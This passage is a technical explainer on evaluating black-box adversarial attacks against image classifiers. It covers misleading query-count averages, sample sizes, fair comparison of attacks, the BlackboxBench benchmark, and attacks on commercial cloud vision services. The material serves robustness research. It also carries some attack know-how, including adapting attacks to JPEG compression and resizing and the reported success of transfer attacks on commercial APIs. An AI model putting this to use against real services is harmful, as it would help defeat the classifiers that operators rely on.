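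Carlini and colleagues also want designers to publish their code, attack settings and the exact model they tested. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the defences from the 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short results table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a huge table of similar attacks that nobody has adapted to the defence.

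### Why average query counts mislead

Papers on query attacks usually report the average number of queries per successful attack. This penalises an attack for succeeding on difficult pictures. Suppose attack A succeeds on five easy pictures in 100 queries each and fails on five hard ones. Attack B succeeds on the easy ones in 50 queries each and on the hard ones in 1,000 each. B is better on every picture, but it averages 525 queries per success, compared with 100 for A.

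This happened in Andriushchenko and colleagues' own comparison under an ℓ2 limit. The table gives their results for Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet network, with a budget of 10,000 queries. The last column is a recalculation that counts every failed attack as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Failure rate | Average, successes only | Average on pictures all three attacks broke | Average with failures included |
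|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 35.5% | 651 | 647 | about 3,970 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 | about 1,730 |
| Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | – | about 2,320 |

SimBA looks by far the fastest by the usual average, but it failed on more than a third of the pictures. On the pictures that all three attacks broke, Square Attack needed just over half as many queries as SimBA. Square Attack's overall average rises to 1,100 because the other pictures it broke must have taken between 1,900 and 2,800 queries each on average.

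Comparing attacks only on pictures that all of them broke is fairer, but it leaves out the hard pictures, and adding another weak attack would leave out more. Counting each failed attack as having used the full query budget avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the budget. Plotting success rate against the number of queries avoids both problems.

The same bias can distort conclusions about defences. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded much less often than attacks on an ordinary one, but took about as many queries. They concluded that adversarial training lowers the success rate without making attacks much slower, whereas random noise mainly makes them slower. But their average query counts leave out failed attacks, which may have used the whole budget, so the averages show only that successful attacks took about as many queries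 on both kinds of network.

### How many pictures to attack

If a model keeps a share p of n randomly chosen pictures, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If accuracy is measured at 50% on 100 pictures, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the accuracy on the full test set could easily be 41% or 59%. The standard error falls to 1.6 points with 1,000 pictures and 0.5 points with 10,000.

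Testing two attacks on the same pictures makes them easier to compare, provided that the paper reports how many pictures each attack broke that the other missed. Suppose attack A breaks 55 pictures out of 100 and attack B breaks 50. If A breaks all 50 of B's pictures and five more, it is probably the stronger attack. If A breaks 25 that B misses and B breaks 20 that A misses, the difference could easily be chance.

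Zheng and colleagues checked whether 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, are enough to compare attacks. They drew five such sets at random and found that the attacks ranked consistently across them, with little variation in success rates. Individual images varied a great deal in how hard they were to attack, and some resisted every attack or required a very large number of queries.

For a fixed amount of computing time, testing more pictures means allowing fewer queries on each. Running 5,000 queries on each of 10,000 pictures takes up to 50 million model calls. An attack stops when it succeeds, so robust models take the most calls to test. If the attack fails on 70% of the pictures, those alone account for 35 million calls. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) put the speed of a model on local hardware at more than 100 queries per second. At 100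 per second, 50 million calls take nearly six days.

The same 50 million calls would allow 50,000 queries on each of 1,000 pictures. The standard error would rise from about 0.5 to 1.6 points, but if the longer runs lower accuracy by five points, they are the better choice. A tester who needs only the combined accuracy can save time by running the query attack just on the pictures that the white-box attacks failed to break.

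### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Suya and colleagues argue that many comparisons between black-box attacks are unfair because the attackers know different things. They classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, what the target returns, how closely the attacker's own data resemble the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

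Sorting the 164 attacks in this way left many combinations empty. None of the attacks was designed for an attacker who has plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's training data, although Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic case. Such an attacker can collect pictures from the internet but can't get a company's private training set.

Suya and colleagues also showed that unequal knowledge can produce a misleading ranking of attacks. An attack called ODS-RGF uses four substitute models to choose its queries, and its designers had compared it with Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four substitutes in the simplest way they could, by first trying a transfer attack and then running Square Attack on the pictures on which that failed.

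| Attack | Uses the substitutes | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF looked almost twice as efficient as its rival, but when both attacks had the same knowledge, it needed more than ten times as many queries. The transfer attack probably succeeded on most of the images by itself. If the remaining images took about 2,317 queries each, they made up only one in twenty of the total.

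They also propose adding running time to comparisons of attacks. Papers on transfer attacks usually give each attack the same number of steps, but a step takes much longer in some attacks than in others. With 100 steps each, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM. But it was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes for each batch of five images.

In one comparison of query attacks, RayS was tested against BayesOpt, a label-only attack that chooses each query using a statistical model of the target. BayesOpt succeeded more often for the same small number of queries, but RayS succeeded far more often for the same computing time. Someone who pays for each query might prefer BayesOpt, while someone who can query a copy of the model without limit, but can't inspect it, would choose RayS. When the model returned scores, Square Attack beat the corresponding version of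 BayesOpt on both measures.

These experiments used only 100 images, so small differences between attacks may not mean much. Running time also depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written, so it makes sense to report it alongside the number of queries, but not instead of it.

### BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues built BlackboxBench to compare attacks fairly. They rewrote 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks as variations on a few shared programs, so that two attacks of the same kind differ only in the parts their designers changed. They ran nearly all of them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with and without a chosen wrong label, under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, in 14,950 evaluations.

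The clearest result is that substitute models help query attacks. MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack, which all combine queries with substitutes, had the highest success rates at every ε tested and reached them with the fewest queries. This agrees with Suya and colleagues' experiment, but their objection also applies here, because Square Attack was competitive without any substitutes.

Among transfer attacks, SIA, which applies many different transformations to each picture, was best at causing any wrong label. Combining attacks usually helped. The best of 98 pairs, SIA combined with averaging the logits of several substitute models, succeeded on 78.5% of pictures.

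Most of the networks in the benchmark are undefended. It uses five undefended networks and three adversarially trained ones for query attacks on ImageNet, and fourteen and three for transfer attacks. *RobustBlack* criticises black-box attack research in general for testing mainly against weak defences.

### Attacks on deployed services

Wu and colleagues argue that laboratory tests exaggerate how well black-box attacks work on real services. In the programs for several well-known attacks, including Bandits, SimBA and Square Attack, they found that the attacker had access to things a service would hide:

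- **Encoding.** The programs add the changes directly to the numbers that enter the network. A service receives an image file, usually a JPEG, and the compression can discard part of a small change.
- **Resizing.** The programs alter the picture after shrinking it to the network's input size. A real attacker may not know that size and has to alter a larger picture, which leaves many more pixels to search.
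- **Invalid pixel values.** Bandits can produce values below 0 or above 255. A network on the tester's own computer accepts them without an error, but an image file can't contain them.

Testing on a real service is slow and expensive, which helps explain why few researchers do it. Wu and colleagues estimate $1 per 1,000 queries and 0.5 to 2 seconds per query. An experiment with 1,000 queries for each of 1,000 pictures would cost up to $1,000. It would take more than 11 days if the queries ran one after another at one second each.

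One study compared Square Attack, Bandits and SimBA on a local model and through an online interface, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, ε = 0.05 and up to 1,000 queries. Square Attack and Bandits both succeeded less often through the interface and needed more queries. Bandits did worse because shrinking a picture can skip many of its pixels, and changing a skipped pixel has no effect, so the measured slope there is zero. SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of pictures in both settings, too few to show whether the interface made a difference.

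The interface appears to have been DeepAPI, a server that Wu and colleagues built to run three standard networks. Testing on it is a good way to isolate the effect of sending real image files, but it doesn't measure how robust any commercial service is.

Tests on commercial services disagree. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports a transfer attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with two queries per picture. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tried 180 combinations of attack settings on four commercial platforms and found that transfer attacks did poorly on average. But some combinations worked reliably, including one for object recognition that used plain FGSM. A careful attacker would keep the settings that work, so the average over all 180 understates what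 such an attacker could do.

Differences in how testers count successes may also explain part of the disagreement. Commercial services return several labels at once and use their own label names. If a picture of a cat comes back as "mammal, whiskers, carpet", one tester may call that a success and another a failure. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* introduces new measures to deal with this.

### Errors in both directions

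Overstating an attack's strength is an evaluation error, just as understating it is. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack follows the stated rules. Suppose an attack breaks 60 pictures out of 100, but 20 of those only by using pixel values that no image file can hold. The test then shows that robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a paper that reports 40% may have rejected a defence that works. Overstated results could also lead a company to spend its security budget defending against query attacks that would hardly work on its service, and to neglect attackers who crop or blur their pictures.

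Wu and colleagues ran attacks designed for small, uncompressed pictures against a cloud system that compresses and shrinks its inputs, and the attacks did less well. That doesn't show that cloud services are safe, either. JPEG compression didn't stop SPSA when Uesato and colleagues ran the attack through it, and an attacker can adapt to resizing too. Common input sizes are easy to guess, and the attacker could make Square Attack's stripes and squares wide enough to survive the shrinking. Until somebody runs such an attack, the lower success rates measure how well unadapted attacks do on a deployed system, and put only a loose upper limit on its robustness.
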